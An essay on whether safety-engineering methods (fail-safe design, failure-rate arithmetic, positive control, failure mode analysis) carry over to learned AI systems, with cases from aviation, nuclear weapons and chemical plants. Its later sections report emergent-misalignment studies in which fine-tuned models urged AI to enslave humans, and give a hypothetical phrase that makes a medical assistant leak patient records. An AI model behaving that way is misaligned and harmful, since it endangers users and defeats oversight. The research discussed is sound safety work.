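# Whether fail-safe design and positive control can make learned systems safe

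## The two approaches and the systems they are asked to fit

Fail-safe design and positive control are two ways of making a dangerous machine safe. Engineers design a fail-safe machine so that a breakdown leaves it harmless. For example, when the air line on a train's brakes bursts, the brakes clamp and the train stops. Commercial industry pairs this with failure rates, the number of failures expected from a part per hour, mile or use. Positive control, which comes from nuclear weapons, makes the dangerous act impossible unless someone deliberately enables it, so a bomb stays inert if it burns, falls from an aircraft or loses contact with its commanders. Engineers developed both approaches for machines whose makers decided, part by part, what the machine would do. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote, and it is an open question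 how much of either approach carries over to it.

### How four industries arrived at different methods

Safety engineering has never had a single method. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2003) traced the variety to the years after the Second World War, when several industries faced different problems. Airlines had to win over passengers who were afraid to fly. The nuclear power industry faced public debate over its safety, chemical firms were running larger plants containing deadlier chemicals, and the American military was building ballistic missiles.

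An airliner in flight often has no safe state, meaning a condition that the crew can reach from any other and that does no harm while it lasts. Its makers therefore depend on reliable parts. They identify the hazards, which are states of the aircraft that can lead to harm, trace each one to components, and set every component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's limit. The customary figure for any one kind of catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, according to the computer scientist Martyn Thomas in *Safety-Critical Systems* (2017). Makers meet the targets mostly with backups and high-quality parts, and otherwise through what engineers call fly-fix-fly. Investigators reconstruct the cause of an accident, designers change the aircraft so that the same cause cannot lead to another, and the change eventually enters codes and regulations.

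Leveson argues that fly-fix-fly succeeded because airliners change slowly, so the lessons of old aircraft still hold for new ones. When manufacturers introduced something new, such as computer-mediated flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. Leveson later played down the method's role, writing in *Safety III* (2020) that it dominated only in aviation's early days, before there was much science of flight, and that the industry now relies mainly on analysis before an aircraft carries passengers. Investigating accidents still matters, partly because they have become so rare that each one probably exposes an assumption that no longer holds.

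Unlike an airliner, a nuclear reactor can usually be shut down. Designers of nuclear power stations rely on defence in depth, a series of barriers between the fuel and the public. An accident happens only if something disturbs the process and both the protection system and the physical barriers fail. If these three events are independent, the probability of all of them happening together is very low. Leveson notes that designers assumed independence because each safeguard worked on a different physical principle, and that this assumption no longer holds when software replaces the physical devices.

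In the chemical industry, pressure to improve safety came more from insurers than from regulators, which is why its engineers speak of "loss prevention". Its main hazards for decades have been fire, explosion and toxic release. Engineers often didn't analyse a plant's hazards until its design was nearly fixed, when the only affordable remedy was to add protective devices. Thomas traces many of the techniques that safety engineers still use to chemical plants and oil refineries. Those plants were once simple assemblies of pipes, valves and gauges, whose safety depended on the reliability of each part.

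Defence had no such stock of experience. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people, and pilots got most of the blame. The ballistic missiles of the 1950s had no pilots, so pilot error could not explain why they exploded. Of the 71 missiles in the Atlas F fleet, four exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it, still fuelled, after an exercise. The drive held until the last five feet, when the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100 feet across. Repairs to the fleet would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it after less than two years of a planned ten.

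Fly-fix-fly looked poor after this, and the Department of Defense found it "unacceptable", in Leveson's word, for nuclear weapons. Engineers using it learn from accidents that have already happened, so it can only prevent repeats, and even a first accidental nuclear detonation has to be prevented. The department turned instead to system safety, which starts from hazards rather than broken parts. The work begins early because engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while a project is still a concept. There are seldom any failure data at that stage, so system safety relies mostly on judging what could go wrong and designing it out.

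### The approaches side by side

Positive control goes further than system safety. System safety relies on engineers to identify hazards in advance, but nobody can think of every fire, crash or lightning strike that a bomb might suffer over decades of storage and transport. Weapon designers therefore concentrated on the one outcome they had to prevent and built barriers against it that would hold in any accident.

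| | Failure rates and fail-safe design | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of confidence | Records of how often parts fail, and arithmetic that combines them | The physical behaviour of a few simple barriers |
| What designers must know | How parts fail, how often, and which state is safe | Which act to prevent, and how the barriers behave under stress |
| When something breaks | A backup takes over, or the machine moves to its safe state | The dangerous act stays impossible |
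| Main cost | Spare parts, long records, slow change | Readiness: the machine may also stay inert when its owners need it |

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) called the weapon designers' solution brilliant. She credited it to three "positive measures" and to the use of simple mechanical devices instead of software. The measures are, roughly, isolation (barriers), incompatibility (an enabling signal that nothing else can imitate) and inoperability (vital parts that fail before the barriers do). Her evidence is that there was no nuclear detonation in accidents such as the aircraft crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The record is good, but it covers few accidents, and the bombs in those two crashes predated the mature form of the three-part scheme. The stronger argument for positive control is that an engineer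 can heat or crush a barrier in a laboratory and see whether it holds.

In practice the approaches overlap. Designers of nuclear weapons use fail-safe design when they build the internal safety switches to fail in the open, harmless position, and the United States sets numerical limits on the probability of an accidental detonation. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) applies "fail-safe" to nuclear forces as a whole, including the command and communication systems around the weapons. Civil systems also use positive control. *Safety III* lists among ordinary civil safeguards the device that disables a car's ignition unless the gear selector is in "park". The main difference is that, in an accident no analysis covered, an airliner's designers rely on margins and the crew, while a bomb's designers rely on inert barriers.

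### Three meanings of "positive control"

The term itself causes trouble, because people who work on nuclear weapons use it for nearly opposite things.

In the safety sense, positive control means using positive measures, which are features added specifically to prevent a dangerous act. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) requires positive measures to prevent deliberate arming, launch or release except at the direction of competent authority. These measures include procedures and guards as well as hardware. Leveson uses the same phrase for protection against accidents, and in both uses the weapon does nothing until a proper order arrives.

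The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, used the name "Positive Control" for a launch procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, describes it under its earlier name, "Fail Safe". Bombers would take off on warning of an attack, fly to a given point on their route, and turn for home unless they received a "go" message. In tests the message reached 95 percent of the aircraft. The other 5 percent would have turned back, so a radio fault would have made the attack smaller but would not have started a war. President Eisenhower approved the system that year, by then under its new name, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

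As in the safety sense of the term, silence leads to the harmless outcome, but the procedure protected against less than its name suggests. The Air Force promised the Joint Chiefs that launching bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". Yet armed bombers can crash, and the accidents in Spain and Greenland, which scattered radioactive debris, ended routine airborne alert. Burr (2010) cites a former B-52 pilot's recollection that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. If the pilot is right, control depended on the crews' discipline rather than on the aircraft.

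The remaining sense of positive control is the one used in the study of nuclear command. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the "always/never" dilemma, which is that weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. Positive control refers to the "always" half and negative control to the "never" half. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01 Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing* likewise uses positive control to mean that commanders can always use the weapons. A student of nuclear command would therefore classify the safety engineer's positive control as negative control.

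Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that measures for one half of the dilemma can damage the other. If a president hands launch authority to lower commanders in advance, a surprise attack is less likely to disarm the country, but a confused or disobedient officer is more likely to use a weapon. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, stop a thief from using a weapon, but they also stop an authorised crew that lacks the code. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third demand, for unusually strict civilian control, which can worsen the conflict. Positive control in the safety sense therefore makes a system less useful, and its owners have to be willing to accept that.

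### What a learned system is

A neural network, the most common kind of learned system, is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with more or less random parameters. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the one the engineers want, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of error, but they do not write the rule the trained network uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamppost. Nor can they read that rule from the parameters as a programmer reads code. A language model is a network trained this way to continue text, usually with further training towards answers that people prefer. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser, and repeatedly acts,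 looks at the result and acts again.

The older terms for failure fit learned systems badly. A valve sticks because it has corroded, but when a network mistakes a white lorry for sky, nothing has worn out and the arithmetic has run as intended. Thomas distinguishes random failures, caused by wear and ageing, from systematic ones, which come from the design and recur under the same conditions. Most errors in learned systems are closer to the systematic kind, but engineers cannot fix them by editing a line of code, and retraining the network to correct one response may change others. Many language models also select words partly at random, so the same conditions may not reproduce an error.

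Leveson's comparison of industries suggests that learned systems belong with defence and space projects rather than with airliners. Fly-fix-fly and component targets suited airliners because the designs hardly changed. Defence and space projects had unproven technology, constant redesign and limited scope for testing, and learned systems share these features, often to a greater degree. In 2019 she concluded that AI is "unassurable" and that nobody should put it into the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly starts from the demand that the large general-purpose models now entering military use meet the same risk thresholds as any other safety-critical system. Neither position establishes what a learned system could safely do behind barriers that are not themselves learned.

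### Unlisted circumstances and unlisted responses

People often say that nobody can list the failures of AI in advance. This claim conflates two difficulties: listing the circumstances a system will meet and listing the ways it will respond to them. The two approaches cope with these difficulties very differently.

The Atlas elevator is a case of an unlisted circumstance, because its designers never considered lowering a fuelled missile. If anyone had raised the possibility, an engineer could have worked out the result on paper from the weights and the strength of the drive. Leveson's 2019 paper describes a case in which the circumstance was planned but apparently nobody involved had expected the software's response. A Navy pilot, following the instructions for a test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software found an antenna in the dummy's path and launched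 a live missile from a better position instead. A programmer had written the substitution rule, and a sufficiently careful reader of the specification could have found it, but a learned system may have no such rule to find.

Thomas makes much the same distinction for conventional software. An engineer may be unsure which inputs a program will receive, and may separately be unsure whether a given input will trigger a failure, because nobody knows the total behaviour of a complex program. More testing helps with both, but unequally. Each test adds one circumstance to the list, but gives evidence about responses to the untested circumstances in between only if the system behaves similarly in similar conditions. Engineers can safely assume this of a steel beam but need to establish it case by case for a neural network.

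Nuclear weapons posed an extreme version of the circumstance problem and a mild version of the response problem. Their designers could not predict what would happen to a bomb, but they knew what its materials would do when hot, crushed or wet, and they could choose materials they understood. Positive control relied on that knowledge instead of a list of possible accidents. With a learned system that works in the open world, designers may be unable to predict either the circumstances or the system's responses. An agent with a web browser will encounter pages that nobody has written yet, and its designers cannot confidently predict what it will do even with the pages they already have.

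The response problem is harder for some systems than for others. A network that sorts X-rays into "refer" and "do not refer" has two possible outputs, so a hospital can plan for either kind of mistake without knowing which images will cause it. An agent that can write and run its own programs has many more possible actions. Its designers would have to either predict what it will do or limit what it can do, and a limit helps only if they can predict how the limit will work when the agent acts on it.

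## Where failure rates come from and whether learned systems have them

The maker of a hydraulic pump knows roughly how many fail in a million hours, even though an airline cannot tell which one will fail next month. Designers can use figures like this to work out whether an aircraft needs two pumps or three. If a learned system had a failure rate in the same sense, engineers could use it in the same calculation without predicting individual mistakes. Whether it has one depends on what a failure rate means and how anyone can know it.

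### From one in a billion to a single part

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours seems excessive for a single aircraft, but less so for a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the probability of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 0.1. An airliner also has many systems whose failure could destroy it. If each aircraft has a hundred of them, and each system just meets the target, the fleet would have about ten such accidents on average over those 30 years.

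Engineers check a design against the target with a fault tree, a technique that Leveson traces to complex weapon programmes such as the Minuteman missile. They put the accident at the top of a diagram and work down to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause it.

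In an invented aircraft, pilots can lose control of the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, in two ways. The elevator's only linkage may jam, or both of the hydraulic systems that power it may fail. The designers divide the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour equally between the two, allowing 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. The linkage has no backup, so it must meet that figure alone. Either hydraulic system can power the elevator if the other fails. If they fail independently, then on a one-hour flight each can have a failure rate as high as the square root of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 45,000 hours.

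Suppose the available hydraulic systems fail at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the linkage jams at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The check then goes up the tree:

- AND gate, both hydraulic systems fail: (2 × 10⁻⁵) × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰
- OR gate, that or a jam: 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

The design passes. The exact OR gate formula also subtracts the probability of both events happening, but that is too small to matter here. But on a ten-hour flight, each hydraulic system has ten times as long to fail, so the AND gate gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the flight, or 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the design misses its target. It also misses if the two systems share a weakness, because multiplying their probabilities is only valid when they fail independently.

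### Counting failures

The figures at the bottom of the tree come from counting past failures. A factory makes thousands of identical pumps, airlines run them for millions of hours, and workshops record the failures. When a new aircraft uses the same pump, engineers reuse the old figure. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) compares this with how armies rate infantry rifles by their past failures. The method assumes that future use will resemble past use. Much of the American army's rifle data lost its value in Vietnam, where the air was unusually humid and discipline among the troops had changed.

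Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mechanical engineer can also choose, within limits, how reliable a physical part will be by setting its design and manufacturing parameters. Engineers can build the part to withstand more stress than it will meet in service. Software designers have little of this control because software failures come from design faults that every copy of the program shares.

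The failure rate of a whole aircraft is harder to measure than that of a pump. Regulators have to approve the aircraft before it carries passengers, when it has no service record, and testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take over 114,000 years. They therefore test the parts and combine the results, as in the elevator example. Downer argues that this should not work. To certify an engine, regulators fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still dispute the number, type and speed of the birds. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on another more likely. Doubts this small hardly matter in most engineering, but they can make a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours unreliable.

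Most airliners have nevertheless proved about as reliable as regulators said they would be, once they had flown enough for anyone to check. Downer argues that regulators really base their confidence on the performance of earlier aircraft, rather than on the tests and calculations. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well. This works because a new airliner differs little from earlier ones. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used computer-mediated controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them, although both promised large fuel savings. Accidents also revealed problems that tests had missed. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows, which pressurisation tests had failed to reveal. Later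 airliners were similar enough for the lesson to remain useful.

Concorde is Downer's example of what happens without that continuity. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unprecedented cruising height. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while Boeing 737s made about 232 million. Downer concludes from its one crash, near Paris in 2000, that it was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. But by the usual statistics, one crash in that many flights fits a true rate anywhere between one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. This uncertainty supports his broader argument, because even after 27 years nobody could say with confidence how safe Concorde was.

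Downer probably gives analysis too little credit. Leveson has argued more recently that the industry relies mainly on analysis before an aircraft enters service. The two accounts are compatible, because an engineer who analyses a small change to a familiar aircraft only has to be right about the change. For a design with no close predecessor, the analysis has to support the whole claim about its failure rate, and Downer gives good reasons to think analysis cannot support a rate of one in a billion.

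A failure rate is harder to estimate for a product that changes every few months than for Concorde, which stayed the same for 27 years. When a company replaces one language model with another, the old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional programs. They also considered relying on the record of the developer's method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would give 11/12, leaving about an 8 percent chance that the next one was unsafe.

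### The limit on testing

Could a developer skip the history and simply test the new product for long enough? There is a short calculation that gives the answer. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n clean hours, a tester wants to know the highest failure rate that is still credible. By convention, this is the rate at which a record that clean would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

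e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without failing, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/n per hour. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, n has to be about 3 billion hours, which is 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand machines running at once. If a single failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test has to run more than 50 percent longer to support the same claim. These figures assume that the system doesn't change during the test, that the test resembles real use, and that someone notices every failure.

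In the elevator example, each hydraulic system needs 150,000 hours of testing without a failure to support its failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A hundred systems tested at once could accumulate those hours in nine weeks. The linkage would need 7.5 billion hours, so its makers have to rely on generous strength margins and the record of similar linkages. In general, laboratory tests can show that a part is reliable enough if it has a backup, but not if its failure alone would cause a disaster.

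Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same limit by treating probability as a degree of belief. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. Strong prior confidence could raise the odds, but an engineer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed the program could achieve that before the test began.

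In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software. They assumed a program that handles ten inputs per second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which means it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, testing one copy of the program would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

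They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target sooner. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures appear and get fixed first, which leaves the ones that rarely appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

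Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failure. They object to most models of debugging, which assume that every fix works or that the bad ones average out. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) told British nuclear regulators that changes to software have much less predictable effects than changes to conventional machinery. The effects of retraining a neural network are especially hard to predict.

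Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system acts only once a month and each trial takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at the target rate. They set such systems aside because flight computers act many times a second, but these systems are important in other fields. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

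Protective systems are the obvious candidates, since a system that shuts down a plant in an emergency may act less than once a year. Industry grades such functions by safety integrity level, which limits how often they may fail when called on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* gives these limits as examples of established risk thresholds. The same 3/n rule gives the number of trials without a failure each limit requires.

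| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted probability of failure per demand | Clean trials needed for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Staging 30,000 realistic emergencies is a lot of work, but a laboratory can do it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidance for the British nuclear industry set its limit at about this point, and engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues recommended that, in general, safety cases (an operator's arguments that a system is safe) should not depend on more reliability than anyone can demonstrate, and they considered the demonstrable levels "quite modest". Testing alone could show that a learned system meets some of these levels, provided that the system only makes occasional,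 well-defined decisions and the trials resemble the real emergencies.

### Whether a learned system has a failure rate at all

Butler and Finelli remark that a program is, strictly speaking, either correct or incorrect. It only seems to fail at random because the world sends it inputs at random. The same is true of a learned system, apart from any chance in how it picks its words. Its failure rate per use is therefore an average:

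failure rate = sum over all inputs x of q(x) × f(x)

Here q(x) is how often input x occurs, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. Training determines f, but q depends on who uses the system and where.

The failure rate changes when q changes, even if the system stays the same. Leveson's example is that birds are much more likely to bring down an aircraft at Midway Island than at most other places. For a machine, an engineer can often measure how two places differ in heat, load or vibration, and correct for the difference. Littlewood and Strigini found no similar measure for software. They called it a truism that the same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others, but wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

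Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the input. Suppose that a certain phrase always makes a medical assistant reveal other patients' records, and that ordinary users type it once in ten billion requests, giving a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰. If someone publishes the phrase and it then appears in one request in a million, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold to 10⁻⁶, although the model has not changed. Against a determined attacker, the useful figure is the highest value of f that the attacker can find, which can be high even when the average over ordinary use is very low.

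A learned system does have a failure rate, as real as a pump's, but only for a particular version, a particular mix of inputs, and a stated assumption about attackers. Without all three, a claim that a model "fails 0.1 percent of the time" has no definite meaning.

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions. Their operators can count miles and crashes, limit the cars to certain streets and weather, and compare the results with human drivers on the same streets. The standard is much lower than in aviation. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 300 times the aviation figure. By the 3/n rule, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A thousand cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would cover that distance in three years. Injuries are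 much more common than deaths, so the same fleet would have a usable injury rate far sooner.

Even here, the figure applies only to the software and conditions it was measured under. If the software was updated during those three years, the record covers more than one version, and a record from dry, mapped city streets does not carry over to snow. Because every car in the fleet runs the same software, one bad update can affect a thousand cars on the same morning, whereas human drivers make different mistakes on different days. An average from years without such a failure does not reveal this risk.

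Language models are much further from the conditions, partly because their users can type anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped in families of four. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time if its errors are independent. By the same arithmetic, an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right is much less likely to succeed.

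The exam also shows how much the average failure rate depends on the mix of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a company that used the same models only for text could expect a different failure rate. Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, their results do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Even if a model had answered all 544 questions correctly, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that its failure rate was below about one in 180.

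Testers of language models have one advantage over testers of flight computers. A model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so a tester with access to those numbers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear, even if its probability is one in a million. The tester can do this for a few thousand prompts, see how the highest probability grows as the sample grows, and extend the trend to the millions of prompts that the model will receive in use. This could save a great deal of testing, but it is an extrapolation, so Littlewood and Strigini's condition for debugging data also applies here, that the observed process has to resemble the one being predicted. The method does not cover attackers who write prompts unlike any in the sample, or harmful answers that the tester did not think to look for.

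Popular models also accumulate experience quickly. If people held 10 million conversations with a model at any one time, it would pass 3 billion hours of use in less than two weeks. A model that lasts only a few months could therefore have a longer record than any airliner, so the rapid replacement of models is less of an obstacle than Downer's argument first suggests. But the record would be less reliable than an airliner's, because air crashes are hard to miss and a model's failures can go unreported. If a patient follows wrong advice about a dose and never reports it, the conversation counts as a success. Because the record comes from use rather than testing, the public also suffers the failures that establish the rate.

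### Whether AI developers have lowered the bar

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* accuses AI developers of abandoning established risk thresholds. In older industries, according to the paper, society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must show that a system stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the risks of routine living. But AI companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability, and they support the promise with general tests. The paper compares this unfavourably with aviation, where regulators certify each design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

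The best reply is that the older industries never demonstrated such figures for their own software either. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance for certifying software on civil airliners, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Certifiers relied on good practice and documentation instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at the top safety integrity level but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

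This reply is correct about the history, but it is a weak defence of current practice. Littlewood and Strigini did not approve of certifying software on other grounds, and thought that guidelines on good practice fell far short of the assurance needed. Developers of learned systems lack the failure rate, and because nobody can read a neural network's parameters as code, they also lack much of the evidence that aviation accepted in its place.

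The paper also rejects average human performance as a threshold, on the grounds that AI systems fail in ways that are unpredictably different from people's. This goes too far. Littlewood and Strigini observed that human surgery is known to be quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk to patients. The same reasoning applies to driving. When a machine takes over a job people already do, it would be odd to ignore their injury rate if it is known. Unfamiliar kinds of failure are a reason to count injuries carefully and to watch for failures that affect many machines at once. The objection is much stronger for tasks that no person has done before, because there is no human record to compare with.

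The paper's remaining objection is about who sets the threshold. A company that chooses its own limit after seeing its own results can always pass, even if every model's failure rate is known precisely.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding the impasse by designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under the British nuclear limit, designers may not assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they have to provide separate safety mechanisms for when it fails. For a learned system, the evidence might support only a figure of one failure in a thousand demands, or one in a hundred, and its designers would have to make the rest of the plant safe enough to tolerate that failure rate.

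## Listing what can go wrong before it happens

Engineers can build a plant to tolerate a component's failures only if they know what those failures would do. They usually find out by listing them. The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which an analyst goes through a machine part by part and asks how each part could fail and what would happen next. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the part failures that could cause it.

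### Failure mode and effects analysis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set the method out in seven steps:

1. List what each part is supposed to do.
2. List the ways each function could go wrong, which are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10.
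5. Work out how anyone would notice the failure, and score that from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Decide what to do about each failure mode, starting with the highest numbers.

In step 5, engineers normally give a 10 to a failure that nobody would notice. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, which would make an easily spotted fault count as a bigger risk.

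For an invented chemical reactor that relies on cooling water, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water valve | Sticks shut | Reactor overheats | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Temperature sensor | Reads too low | Computer supplies too little water | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Gearbox | Runs low on oil | Gears wear out and stirring stops | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

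Going by the table, the engineers should start with the sensor. This is sensible because a sensor that reads low gives no sign that it is wrong. But the scores are rankings, and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, so multiplying them gives only a crude measure of risk. A fault that would kill everyone on site (10) but is rare (2) and easy to notice (2) scores 40, the same as the gearbox. Careful analysts therefore look at the most severe failures separately, whatever the product of their scores.

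### Accidents in which nothing broke

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who wrote about industrial accidents, described a reactor much like this one. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser above it. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave every control where it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve released the contents into the atmosphere.

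The valve, the sensors and the software all met their specifications. The danger arose because a reasonable rule happened to apply at a bad moment. The table has a row for the gearbox, but an analyst filling it in would think about gears and oil, and would have no reason to ask what the computer was doing with the water at that moment.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in the same kind of accident. According to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, even though it and the legs were both performing correctly.

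In 2014, a safety device made an accident worse at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) points out that the plant's protection devices worked as designed. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it. Closing the outlet also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

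Leveson stresses that some failures are harmless, that some hazards involve no failure, and that preventing failures sometimes conflicts with preventing hazards. At Moerdijk, for example, a more reliable automatic shut-off would have been more likely to trap the gas.

### Why the list gets worse for learned systems

An analyst can sort a conventional program's inputs into groups that the code treats alike. If the program compares a customer's age with 18, a few tests on either side of 18 cover that rule. The analyst has no such groups for a neural network, and there are far too many inputs to try one at a time. A 20-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

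The first step of the analysis, stating what each part is for, also fails for a learned network. An engineer can write down a valve's specified function without mentioning the rest of the plant, but nobody specified a function for any single parameter in a network, and one artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The analyst can instead treat the whole network as one part, but then the table has a single row. Its failure mode is "gives the wrong output", and no one can score it because the effect could be anything from a typing error to a death.

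Training can also produce behaviour that nobody would think to list. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave answers the researchers classed as misaligned about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of its answers recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others offered dangerous advice. An analyst who knew about the training data would have listed insecure code as a risk, but probably not these answers.

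The researchers then repeated the training with requests that explained why the user wanted insecure code, such as for a security class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The misbehaviour apparently depended on the intention that the examples implied, which is hard to capture in a table of parts and functions.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They also report that experts surveyed before the original publication found the result highly unexpected. Researchers at OpenAI found internal patterns associated with the behaviour and could largely reverse it with a few hundred examples of good answers. Developers can therefore add this failure to their lists and test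 for it, but they are doing so after it occurred, as in the fly-fix-fly method of early aviation.

### Starting from the harm

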